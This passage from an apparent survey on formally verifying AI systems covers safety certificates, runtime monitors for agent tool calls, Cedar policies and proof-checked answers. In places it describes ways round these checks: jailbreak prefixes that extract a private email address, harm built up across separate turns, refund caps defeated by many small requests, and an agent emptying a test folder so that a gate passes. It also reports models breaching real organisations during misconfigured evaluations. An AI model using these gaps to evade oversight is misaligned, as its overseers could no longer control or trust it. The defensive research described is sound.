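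The prompts come from a graph. In a graph for certifying safety in conversations, for example, each node is a question that invites a harmful answer, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation, which fails if any reply is harmful. In a harder version, the next question depends on the last reply, moving further from the harmful goal after a refusal and closer to it after a compliant reply.

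This conversation test and two others that Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote in Lumos come from earlier work. One of the other two checks whether a model shows equal regard when it completes the same sentence about a male engineer and a female engineer. The other uses a medical graph of more than 100,000 nodes to generate questions, such as which drug treats one disease but is dangerous for patients with another.

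In their new driving example, they used Scenic to generate road scenes and asked two small open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, questions about each picture. The table gives 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer, from 200 scenes each.

| Question | Correct answer | Model | Clear noon | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the car need to stop? | Yes if there is a barrier | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
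| | | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Always yes | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does a building block the route? | Always no | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's result for right turns in rain a critical safety risk. That seems too strong, because the model declined to turn in poor visibility, which is overcautious rather than dangerous. The failures on the first question are worse. LLaVA answered that the road was clear when shown a barrier straight ahead. Both kinds of error count as wrong answers in a certificate, so its reader needs to know which answers the specification treats as correct.

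The right-turn test also has a loophole, since a model that always answers "yes" passes it. Designers of such tests should include scenes in which the turn is blocked.

### What a prompt certificate depends on

Suppose a judge finds no harmful reply to 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a stated distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval then puts the probability of a harmful reply at no more than 0.37%. This limit holds for prompts drawn from that distribution, but an attacker looks for the prompt most likely to produce a harmful reply. Even an attacker who only draws from the same distribution could expect up to three or four harmful replies per 1,000 attempts.

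The judge's errors also affect the limit. If the judge recognises only half of all harmful replies, the true limit is about twice as high. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and treat building better judges as a separate research problem.

Third, a certificate depends on how the program picks tokens, which is easier to overlook. Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether two small models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-3, would reveal a private email address when the prompt began with instructions designed to break their safety training. A verifier called Beaver bounded the probability of a leak over all possible replies to each prompt, which it can do because a leak in the first part of a reply makes the whole reply a violation. Averaged over ten specifications, the probability that the address stayed private was between 39% and 90% for Llama and between 52% and 76% for Qwen. When one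 reply per prompt was sampled with the default settings, the address stayed private 94–99% of the time for both models. The default settings exclude some replies a model could generate, so a certificate should state the settings, and it lapses if someone changes them.

A safety guarantee weakens quickly as a conversation gets longer. If each turn is certified to be safe with a probability of at least 99%, the guarantee over 100 turns is only 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this bound by grouping the states of a conversation into a few regions and bounding turns within a region separately from moves between regions. In experiments, six models were safer than their certified bounds. This is consistent with the bounds being correct, but it would also happen if they were far too low.

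Certifying each turn separately can also miss harm that builds up over several turns. A user might ask, one question at a time, when a colleague leaves work, what car she drives and which streets on her way home have no cameras. Each answer could pass a check by itself. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation and proposes scoring the whole session. Its test set pairs each unsafe conversation with a harmless one with the same number of user turns, so a detector cannot succeed by flagging long conversations. A specification for a chatbot should therefore apply the judge to the conversation so far, not only to the latest reply.

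### Rules for tool calls

A language model produces text, and a separate program has to carry out any tool call in that text, such as one to delete a file or transfer money. Each call has a name and a list of arguments, which a runtime monitor can check before the program runs the call, just as the car's monitor checks a command before the brakes receive it.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for such checks. Each rule has a triggering event, a list of conditions and a response. For instance, before any bank transfer, if the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent must ask the user. The other possible responses are to stop, take a preset action or make the model reconsider.

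The conditions are yes/no functions of the user's request and the run so far, including the action the agent is about to take, so they can depend on the order of events. For example, a household robot may plan to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. Every step before the last is harmless, and pouring would be fine over a houseplant. The rule blocks pouring here because the laptop is not on a list of things that may get wet.

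Wang and colleagues tested rules on three kinds of agent. Without the rules, a household robot completed between 15% and 79% of the dangerous tasks in nine of ten hazard categories, and with them it completed none. An automated driving system with the rules obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it.

The results for a code-writing agent are more informative. The researchers gave it 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Of the 89 they let through, 58 were in two categories where the agent had not written the faulty code that the instruction asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules detected 91%, in line with the "over 90%" that Wang and colleagues report. Most of the remaining misses were programs with a side channel, a flaw that leaks secrets through something like running time, and the rules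 caught only three of the 25 programs of this kind.

False alarms were fairly common. The researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. For the robot, the rules reduced the share of safe tasks completed from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%.

Checking a rule took under 3 milliseconds, a negligible delay in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average. Waiting for a person to approve an action takes much longer.

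Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks. The high rates therefore show that such rules work on hazards somebody has already listed, but are weak evidence of how well they work on hazards nobody has thought of.

### Cedar policies

Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, puts the monitor in a gateway between the agent and its tools. Its policy feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. A policy for refunds might be:

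```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };
```

The language, Cedar, has no loops and no memory, so a check always ends and the same request always gets the same answer. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that this simplicity also lets a tool translate the policies into logical formulas and prove, for example, that a policy never permits anything or that one policy cancels another.

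It can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose a shop allows bulk discounts except on limited editions, and someone changes the exception to "limited editions in orders of more than 200". An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the tool reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. The post's argument is based on the design of the language, and no measured block rates are given.

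Cedar's lack of memory is also a limitation. Because it evaluates each request separately, a policy that caps each refund at $500 permits ten refunds of $499 to the same customer. A rule about a total or a sequence needs another program to keep the history and supply it with each request. On this platform, that program can run as an interceptor, which HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes as custom code that runs before or after each call.

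### A rule about confidential files

Consider the rule "nothing derived from a confidential file is emailed without approval". In temporal logic, it requires for every message m derived from a confidential file that

G ¬send(m) ∨ (¬send(m) U approve(m)).

In words, either the agent never sends m, or it does not send m until a person has approved it. m must stand for the exact text, attachments and recipients. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a draft and then change it.

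This is a safety property, and the gateway can enforce it by holding back the message. In AgentSpec's notation, the rule is short:

```
rule @confidential_email
trigger SendEmail
check derived_from_confidential
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The gateway can observe sending and approval directly, and the file store can record which files are confidential. Everything else rests on "derived from".

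The simplest test searches the message for passages copied from the file. If the file contains "Third-quarter revenue was £4.2 million" and the agent writes "we took a little over four million this summer", the test finds nothing. It would also fail to detect a translation or a one-word answer to "did we miss the target?"

Security engineers have long used labels to track confidential data. In ordinary software, a value computed from labelled data receives the same label, and the programmer can follow it from one variable to the next. In a language model, every input token can influence every output token, so the programmer cannot trace the labelled data in this way. The only safe policy is to label everything the agent writes after it reads a confidential file.

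That policy labels far too much. Suppose the agent sends 40 emails a day and opens the salary file before sending the sixth. The remaining 35 then need approval, even if only one of them mentions salaries. AWS warns that relying on human approval leads to approval fatigue. A person who has just approved a string of lunch invitations may not read the message about salaries.

A second model could instead judge whether a message reveals anything from the file, which would reduce the number of approvals but again rely on a judge with an unknown error rate. Since June 2026, policies on Amazon's platform have been able to use the results of similar content checks, including one for exposure of sensitive information (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Such a check can probably recognise a card number more reliably than a paraphrased merger plan.

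One could also define m as derived from the file if the agent would have written something else without it. This matches the intuition quite well, but testing it means running the agent again without the file. Because models pick tokens at random, two runs can differ even when the file made no difference.

The most practical solution is to replace the predicate with events that the gateway can observe:

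G (read_confidential → G (send → approved)).

Once the agent has read any confidential file, it may send only messages that a person has approved. This stricter rule implies the original one, provided that confidential content can reach the agent only through reads that the gateway detects. The designer has to ensure this by erasing the agent's memory between sessions, labelling the notes it saves and preventing other agents from passing it text. To reduce the number of approvals, one session can read the confidential files without any email tool while another handles ordinary email.

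### Answers that come with a proof

The third kind of specification applies to a single answer. A model that scores 99% on a benchmark is usually right, but a user cannot tell from the score whether a particular answer is right. If the question has a formal definition of a correct answer, the model can supply a proof with its answer, and a simple program can check the proof.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, develop this idea with interactive proofs, in which a verifier V questions a prover before it accepts or rejects. The verifier is an ordinary program that a person has proved sound:

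for every prover P, every question x and every wrong answer y, Pr[V accepts y] ≤ s,

where s is a small number called the soundness error. Nothing in this statement depends on how the model works or what it was trained to do. It covers a model that tries to deceive the verifier, has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's code.

Their test case is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 1,071 and 462 the answer is 21, and the proof consists of the two numbers −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that

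−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer for any pair of numbers, so s is zero.

An ordinary small transformer trained on this task gave the right answer for 99.8% of test pairs but did not produce proofs. Amit and colleagues then trained models to produce the proof as well. A model trained on examples of accepted proofs proved 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof raised this to 78.3%. The best model, trained on examples that also included intermediate steps of the calculation, proved 96.0%.

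The best model answered 98.6% of questions correctly, including 2.6% for which it gave no valid proof. The verifier rejects these answers as well as wrong ones, so a user cannot tell from a rejection whether the answer was wrong. The verifier is guaranteed to reject a wrong answer to any question, but the model's success rate is an average over questions like those in the test.

In principle the method covers every yes/no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, because all such questions have interactive proofs. One example is whether a finite transition system can reach a bad state. But the prover may need an impractical amount of computing, and Amit and colleagues' training methods so far require a separate model for each task. The researchers also count systems that write proofs in Lean as examples of the same idea. By that standard, Claude was another example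 when it wrote proofs for open-source libraries.

All of these tasks, unlike medical advice and legal strategy, have a definition of a correct answer that a program can check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies trained verifiers, which could extend the approach to tasks that nobody has formalised. However, a trained verifier has no proof of soundness, so using one gives up the guarantee that covers every question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a person as the verifier and allows for mistakes in checking, whereas the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly.

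### Specify at the interface

For most agents, the best place for a specification is the interface between the model and its tools. Events there are discrete, and a program can observe each one and stop it before it takes effect. The designer should write the rules in terms of these events and, where possible, avoid predicates about meaning, such as "harmful" or "derived from".

This works only if the interface is complete. If the agent can run code with internet access, it can send a file's contents without calling the email tool. The facts a rule depends on must also come from a source the model cannot alter. In Amazon's discount example, the customer's status comes from a signed token, while the order quantity comes from the model. If "approved" were one of the arguments the model fills in, the email rule would be worthless.

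Even with a complete set of rules, an agent proven to obey its policy can do harm through permitted actions. It can follow the email rule and still send a customer a false promise, or a cruel message that contains nothing confidential. A coding agent may submit a program that passes every check but has a side channel. Conversation with the user usually doesn't go through the tools, so bad advice given there never reaches the gateway.

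Designers can reduce how much of an agent's behaviour depends on the meaning of text by giving it narrower tools. If the agent can send any text to any address, checking whether a message is safe requires interpreting what it says. If the agent can only choose which customer receives a fixed payment reminder, it cannot leak a file through the wording, and a rule can limit each customer to one reminder a week. This restriction makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer answer a customer's question.

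## Checking that the specification and its assumptions are right

A verifier can return "yes" even if the specification does not say what its authors meant or the model does not match the real system. Consider this rule for the braking car:

G (detected → F₀,₀.₅ braking)

It requires the car to brake within half a second of detecting a pedestrian, so a detector that never fires satisfies it.

### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

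Verification engineers call this problem vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition to Beatty and Bryant in 1994. They defined antecedent failure as the case where a rule of the form "always, if p then q" is checked in a model where p can never be true. Engineers can detect this by running the verifier once more, on the formula G ¬detected, which means "detected is never true". If that formula also holds, the "yes" for the original rule was worthless, because the rule's condition never arises in the model.

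Later definitions apply to any part of any temporal formula. The test is to replace the part with something else and see whether the verdict can change. Replacing "braking" with "false" turns the rule into G (detected → false), which is equivalent to G ¬detected, so the general test includes the older one. Researchers disagree about the definitions when the same part occurs several times in a formula.

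Test runs can also pass vacuously. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies the check to single runs. If a rule requires an acknowledgement within ten seconds of every request, a run without requests passes whatever the system does. Suppose a car maker simulates 1,000 independent trips and all of them pass the braking rule, but the network detects a pedestrian, which triggers the rule, in only 12. If the rule had been triggered in all 1,000 trips, the passes would put the failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence, but 12 passes only put it below 22%.

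Commercial model checkers include vacuity detection as standard. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written gates that control AI agents, such as a command or test suite that must succeed before the agent may continue. A gate that runs every test in a folder may pass if the agent has emptied the folder. The rule about emailing confidential files has the same weakness, since it never holds back a message if no file has been labelled confidential. A simple precaution is to make each gate fail once on purpose before relying on it.

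### Contradictions and deliberate faults

Requirements that each sound sensible can also be impossible to meet together. Suppose one requirement is that the car stays at least 2 m from any obstacle, and another is that it never brakes harder than 3 m/s² while another car follows closely. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s with another close behind and an obstacle appears 50 m ahead, the half-second delay and the 2 m margin leave 38 m for braking. Stopping in that distance requires braking at 5.3 m/s².

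The two requirements are satisfiable, because a solver can easily find a single run that meets both, such as one in which nobody follows the car. They are not realisable, because no controller can guarantee both for every way the driver behind might behave. Designers should check that requirements are realisable before they spend weeks training a network to meet them.

Another check is to put deliberate faults into the model and see whether the specification detects them. The table shows this check for a car that travels at 20 m/s and should detect the obstacle at 50 m.

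| Deliberate fault | G (d ≥ 2) | Rule about detection |
|---|---|---|
| The network never detects anything | Violated | Holds |
| The brakes take 0.8 s to take hold | Violated (0.7 m left) | Violated |
| The brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6 | Violated (0 m left) | Holds |
| The car brakes all the time, even on an empty road | Holds | Holds |

The last fault passes both rules, so the specification is missing a requirement that the car drive when the road is clear.

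A tool can automate this by changing the value of one variable in one state of the model at a time. If the specification still holds after the change, it does not cover that state. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* gives the example of a request followed by two states that both grant it. Neither state is covered, because either grant alone satisfies the specification. An uncovered state may therefore be a deliberate backup. If a radar and a camera can each trigger the brakes, the specification still holds when one of them is disabled, so a designer who wants both to work has to require both in the specification.

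### How well people read and write formulas

All these checks end with a person deciding whether a formula is the right one. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people do this in linear temporal logic. The project began after two of them attended a talk by a roboticist whose introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

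They first had 90 students write and answer questions for each other, which showed where people disagreed. They then gave the most revealing questions to three more groups. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

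Error rates in everyday work are probably lower than these, because the questions were chosen to be tricky and most participants had no tool to test their formulas. But writing a formula was clearly harder than reading one, and in practice a wrongly written formula does the most damage.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out the G operator, which means "always". Without its G, the braking rule becomes "detected → F₀,₀.₅ braking", which applies only to the first moment of the trip. If the network detects nothing at that moment, the formula holds whatever happens afterwards.

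Many participants also misread "until". In the logic, "p until q" requires q to happen eventually, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 gave answers that ignored this requirement. Another frequent wrong answer was G(red) U ¬red. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but under the usual definition a run in which the light is off from the start satisfies it. Project teams can expect to make similar mistakes, since even specialists make them.

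In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can judge a specification against a goal. They showed 62 adults a capture-the-flag game on a grid and constraints, written in signal temporal logic, on how the blue team may move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that meets the constraints wins the game for blue, some permitted plan loses, or no plan meets the constraints. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

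On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Errors of this kind are the more dangerous ones, because they mean approving a specification that permits the accident it should prevent.

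Rewriting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, though only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The participants had only a short introduction to the notation, and most came from the general public, so the result may not carry over to engineers reviewing a system they know. But Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claim such specifications are easy for people to interpret, and none had tested this on anyone but its authors. A specification review should therefore consist of asking each colleague for a run that the formula permits but that they would not accept, rather than asking whether the formula looks right.

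### Translation by language models

Engineers increasingly have language models write the formulas. In the project that proved 123 open-source libraries free of crashes, for example, Claude turned existing tests into specifications. A small trusted program can check a model's proof, but no such program can check whether a formula matches the original requirement, because that requirement exists only in English and in people's heads.

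Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend using foundation models as assistants that propose specifications and point out missing assumptions, but never to decide whether a specification is right. They want engineers to check each generated specification for correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, a traceable link to a requirement and agreement with how the system behaves. A formula can pass the first three checks and still mean the wrong thing, as the vacuous braking rule does.

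Anyone who measures how well a model translates should therefore test what its formulas mean. If a trusted formula exists, a solver can check whether the two are logically equivalent. If not, one can collect runs that people have labelled as good or bad, then report the share of good runs that the formula accepts and the share of bad runs that it rejects. Both figures are needed because the formula "true" scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while "false" scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

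Models can also help by producing several candidate specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases in which two candidates differ. For the requirement "brake when a pedestrian is near, until the road is clear", one candidate might use the ordinary "until", which requires the road to become clear eventually, and another a weak "until", which also allows the car to brake forever. They differ on a run in which a pedestrian stands in front of the car and never leaves. Many people would miss the difference between the two formulas, but an engineer who sees this run will say at once that standing still is acceptable, so the second candidate is right.

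### Learning a specification by asking about runs

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, turn this into a complete method:

1. The user labels a few runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival formula, constructs a run on which the two disagree, and asks the user to label that run.
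4. It discards every formula that contradicts the new label and repeats until nothing distinguishes the remaining formulas from the hypothesis.

In their example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. At one point the program's hypothesis requires only that a delivery follows every pickup. The program then shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects it, which rules out the hypothesis. The user also gives a hint in plain English, that an object should be delivered after it is picked up. With this hint, the program finds the right formula after 16 labels instead of 20.

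In tests with 36 target formulas, the program found every target when it compared the hypothesis with all its rivals. After an initial ten runs, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels, with up to 5.1 million candidates. Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no lasting harm if the program used them only to decide which formulas to try first.

However, the "user" in these tests was a program that knew the target formula and never made a mistake. Each label permanently removes all formulas that contradict it, so one wrong label can remove the right formula. The formula must also be small enough for the program to list. Users only have to judge behaviour, so the method does avoid the task that people did badly in the two reading studies. Tests with real users could measure how often they mislabel a run, and whether asking about some runs twice is enough to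 correct for it.

### Checking the assumptions

Even the right formula is useful only where the proof's assumptions hold. For a vehicle, the most important assumptions make up its operational design domain. For the braking car they might be:

- The car travels at no more than 20 m/s.
- The obstacle is stationary and comes into view at least 50 m away.
- The road gives enough grip to brake at 6 m/s².
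- It is daylight, with no fog or snow.

The theorem then has the form "if these conditions hold, the car keeps its distance", so it can be vacuous, like other "if p then q" statements. If a lorry often hides obstacles until they are 30 m away, the theorem does not cover those encounters. A manufacturer should therefore report what share of real driving falls inside the domain.

AI developers can also make false assumptions of this kind. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that should have been isolated from the outside world but were misconfigured.

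Zheng and colleagues propose writing such assumptions into the contract of each learned component, including the quality of the sensor data, the longest delay and the operational design domain. If an assumption fails, the component should return "unknown". A planner that receives "unknown" from the camera network can slow down, which it would have no reason to do after "no obstacle".

Recorded drives can refute a model or show how far to trust it. The hybrid automaton with ranges for the brake delay and the braking force allows stopping distances between 36.6 and 52 m from 20 m/s, so a single stop of 54 m refutes it. If 3,000 independent stops all fall within that range, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of stops under the same conditions fall outside it. The data for each stop should include the delay and the deceleration as well as the distance, because a long delay combined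 with strong braking can produce an ordinary distance.

Once the car is in use, a runtime monitor can check some of the assumptions continuously. If the monitor detects ice only when the car brakes, and the icy road limits deceleration to 2 m/s², the car needs 110 m to stop and the warning comes too late. A monitor that uses the temperature and small wheel slips can detect signs of ice earlier and reduce the car's speed to 12.2 m/s (44 km/h). At that speed the car can stop within the usual 43.3 m even at 2 m/s². Dalrymple and colleagues call for monitors that act ahead of time, together with a smaller core specification that a backup system maintains when the car has left its domain.

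A monitor can only check quantities it can measure, such as speed, temperature and light. The proof should not depend on whether a pedestrian behind a parked van is about to step out, because the monitor cannot check that.

### A model that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a system has been proved safe for n steps in a model, and at each step there is a chance of at most ε that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, right at the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. The real system therefore meets its specification with probability at least

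(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the chance of an error is 0.0001 per step, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without one is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A proof that seems to guarantee complete safety then guarantees it with a probability of only 37%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. To guarantee safety with 99% probability over that time, the chance of an error must be about one in a million per step.

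The bound depends heavily on the length of the task. With the same error chance of 0.0001 per step, it is 99.6% for the braking manoeuvre, which takes 3.8 s (38 steps), but only 3% for an hour of driving.

These figures are lower limits, since most errors in a model do not cause an accident. But the multiplication is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. If ε is only the average share of steps on which the model is wrong, the errors could be spread so that every trip of 10,000 steps contains exactly one, which would reduce the guarantee to zero. They could also all fall in one trip out of 10,000, leaving 99.99% of trips free of errors. Anyone who uses this bound in a safety argument should state which of the two ε means and how they measured it.

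### Can the world be modelled well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general approach to AI safety with three parts. A world model predicts what follows from the AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which consequences are acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that others can audit. They call a system with all three "guaranteed safe", and they intend the approach for AI systems far more capable than a brake controller. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and where possible it should include too many possible effects rather than too few.

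Some supporters go further. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes proofs that make harm "impossible according to the laws of physics", no matter how intelligent the adversary is.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that nobody will obtain strong guarantees of this kind against serious AI threats in the near term. One of its examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause the onboard software to fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis Dickson cites, programming and software failures make up about 20% of the total risk of a Mars mission, and about half of all missions have failed. Removing every software failure would therefore lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

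His main argument is that the serious threats involve human bodies and minds, which are too complex to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless, he writes, would require simulating it in a whole human body for years. In 2022, the leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one especially simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need accurate data about its starting point, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only a millionth of a human brain. He expects AI to help with proofs, but to help with models and specifications only when it is too late. Even with a proof, it would be hard to tell whether a given machine is the one the proof describes.

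Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, raises the related objection that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers work directly on listing what could go wrong.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies to both critics that a model need not be exact to be sound (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature, and it does not need complete data about the starting point.

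She applies this to the virus. Predicting how often a patient will cough would take an impossible simulation. She argues that to show a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair would let the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would require modelling only a tiny patch of cell surface.

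Ammann also says that we don't have to choose between absolute proof and mere estimates, since a proof can establish that the probability of failure is at most 1%. A system can still use a short-term guarantee to run for longer. In one design, similar to the car's monitor with its fallback controller, the verifier only has to check that the fallback could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps, so a car can drive for hours even though each proof covers only the next fraction of a second. Finally, she says that cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware can link a proof to a particular machine.

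Ammann seems right about exactness. Dickson's figures about cells and brains show that precise prediction is infeasible, but many safety properties do not require it. The proof for the braking car, for example, needs only limits on distance, speed and braking, not a model of the driver's body. Dickson's claim that supporters promise failure rates of 0% fits Tegmark's talk better than the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which accepts bounds on the probability of harm.

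But whether a model allows everything that can happen is a factual question that no proof can settle, and Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right that this is the real difficulty. The virus check, for example, is sound only if a virus cannot enter a cell in any other way. Herpes simplex needs several of its proteins to work together to get in, so a check of one pair at a time could miss a virus like it. DNA can also do harm without infecting anyone, for instance by making a bacterium produce a toxin.

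Dalrymple and colleagues offer two further replies. One is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is not convincing, because a system carrying out a plan can watch what happens and correct its mistakes, and it needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do.

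They also reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it answers part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because listing what could go wrong is also the first step in writing a world model. Making an assumption explicit does not show that it is correct, but people can examine and monitor it only once it is written down.

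Events since 2024 support each side on different points. Machines can now prove properties of whole software libraries, as Ammann hoped. But these proofs are about software, and the team behind the Signal proof spent most of its effort on specifications, which fits Dickson's view that the difficulty lies there. Dickson also wrote that users of an online chatbot cannot know whether a proof applies to the system that answers them. The FlashProve prototype can now show whether it does, but this takes a lot of computation.

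Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Part of the argument is that the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs is NP-complete even in simplified forms. That alone does not rule out useful guarantees, since verifying neural networks is also NP-complete and the best tool still settled 94% of the problems in this year's competition.

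The remaining dispute depends on the kind of system. Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit problems that depend on what individual people do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. She recommends it for fields with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Dickson expects formal verification to keep making cars and drones safer by checking their simplified models of the world. They disagree most about the cases in between, such as DNA synthesis, where a narrow claim like "this machine cannot make any sequence on this list" is much easier to support than "this machine cannot make anything harmful".

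### Grading a safety argument

Dalrymple and colleagues also provide a scale for each of the three parts, which ranks approaches by how much safety they would give if they worked. A reviewer can use the scales to find the weakest part of a safety argument.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and code | None | No measured guarantee |
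| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, compared with models made by people | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Written by hand for a few limited properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some of the terms | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
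| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Written by hand for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, also guided by internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what it has not yet covered |
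| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The next table grades three of the earlier arguments. The grades are approximate because the descriptions leave room for judgement.

| Safety argument | World model | Specification | Verifier |
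|---|---|---|---|
| The car keeps its distance if it knows the true distance | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The car keeps its distance in images from a trained generator | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| An AI judge accepts a chatbot's replies to random prompts | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The first two arguments have equally strong verifiers, and both could be described as "formally proved" in a press release. But the second, unlike the first, relies on an unverified network for its world model.

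Adding the three grades together makes no sense, because a high grade for the verifier does not compensate for a low one for the world model. A higher level is also not always more useful. For example, the rule that an agent sends no email without approval can reach level 5 for its world model, since it holds whatever happens outside the gateway, but only because it does not cover the email's effect on its reader.

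The scales also grade the kind of evidence, not whether it is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written world models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous for a car model that takes its braking force from a data sheet. If the car's brakes are worn, the model is wrong whatever its level. For each argument, a reviewer should therefore also ask how much of the system's real use the assumptions cover and what the system does when an assumption fails.

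## Recognising systems that existing methods cannot reach

A verifier may run for a week and return "unknown", or a designer may find that there is nothing to give it. What to try next depends on the cause, which four questions can usually find:

1. Is the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every system of this kind?
2. Is it decidable, but too large for any computer?
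3. Does the property lack an accepted definition?
4. Does the environment lack a trustworthy model?

A faster computer helps only when the obstacle is the problem's size, and even then it often doesn't help enough. Many systems face several of these obstacles at once.

### Undecidable problems for neural networks

Verifying a single pass through a ReLU network is decidable, though NP-complete. Verification becomes undecidable when a network runs repeatedly without a time limit or accepts inputs of any length.

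A recurrent network feeds part of its output back into its next input. In *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) proved that every nontrivial property of the function such a network computes is undecidable. A property is nontrivial if some networks have it and others do not, so the result covers robustness to small changes in the input.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies ReLU networks that have at most four neurons per layer and take their own output as their next input. Even for networks this narrow, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some starting point in one box ever leads to a point in another.

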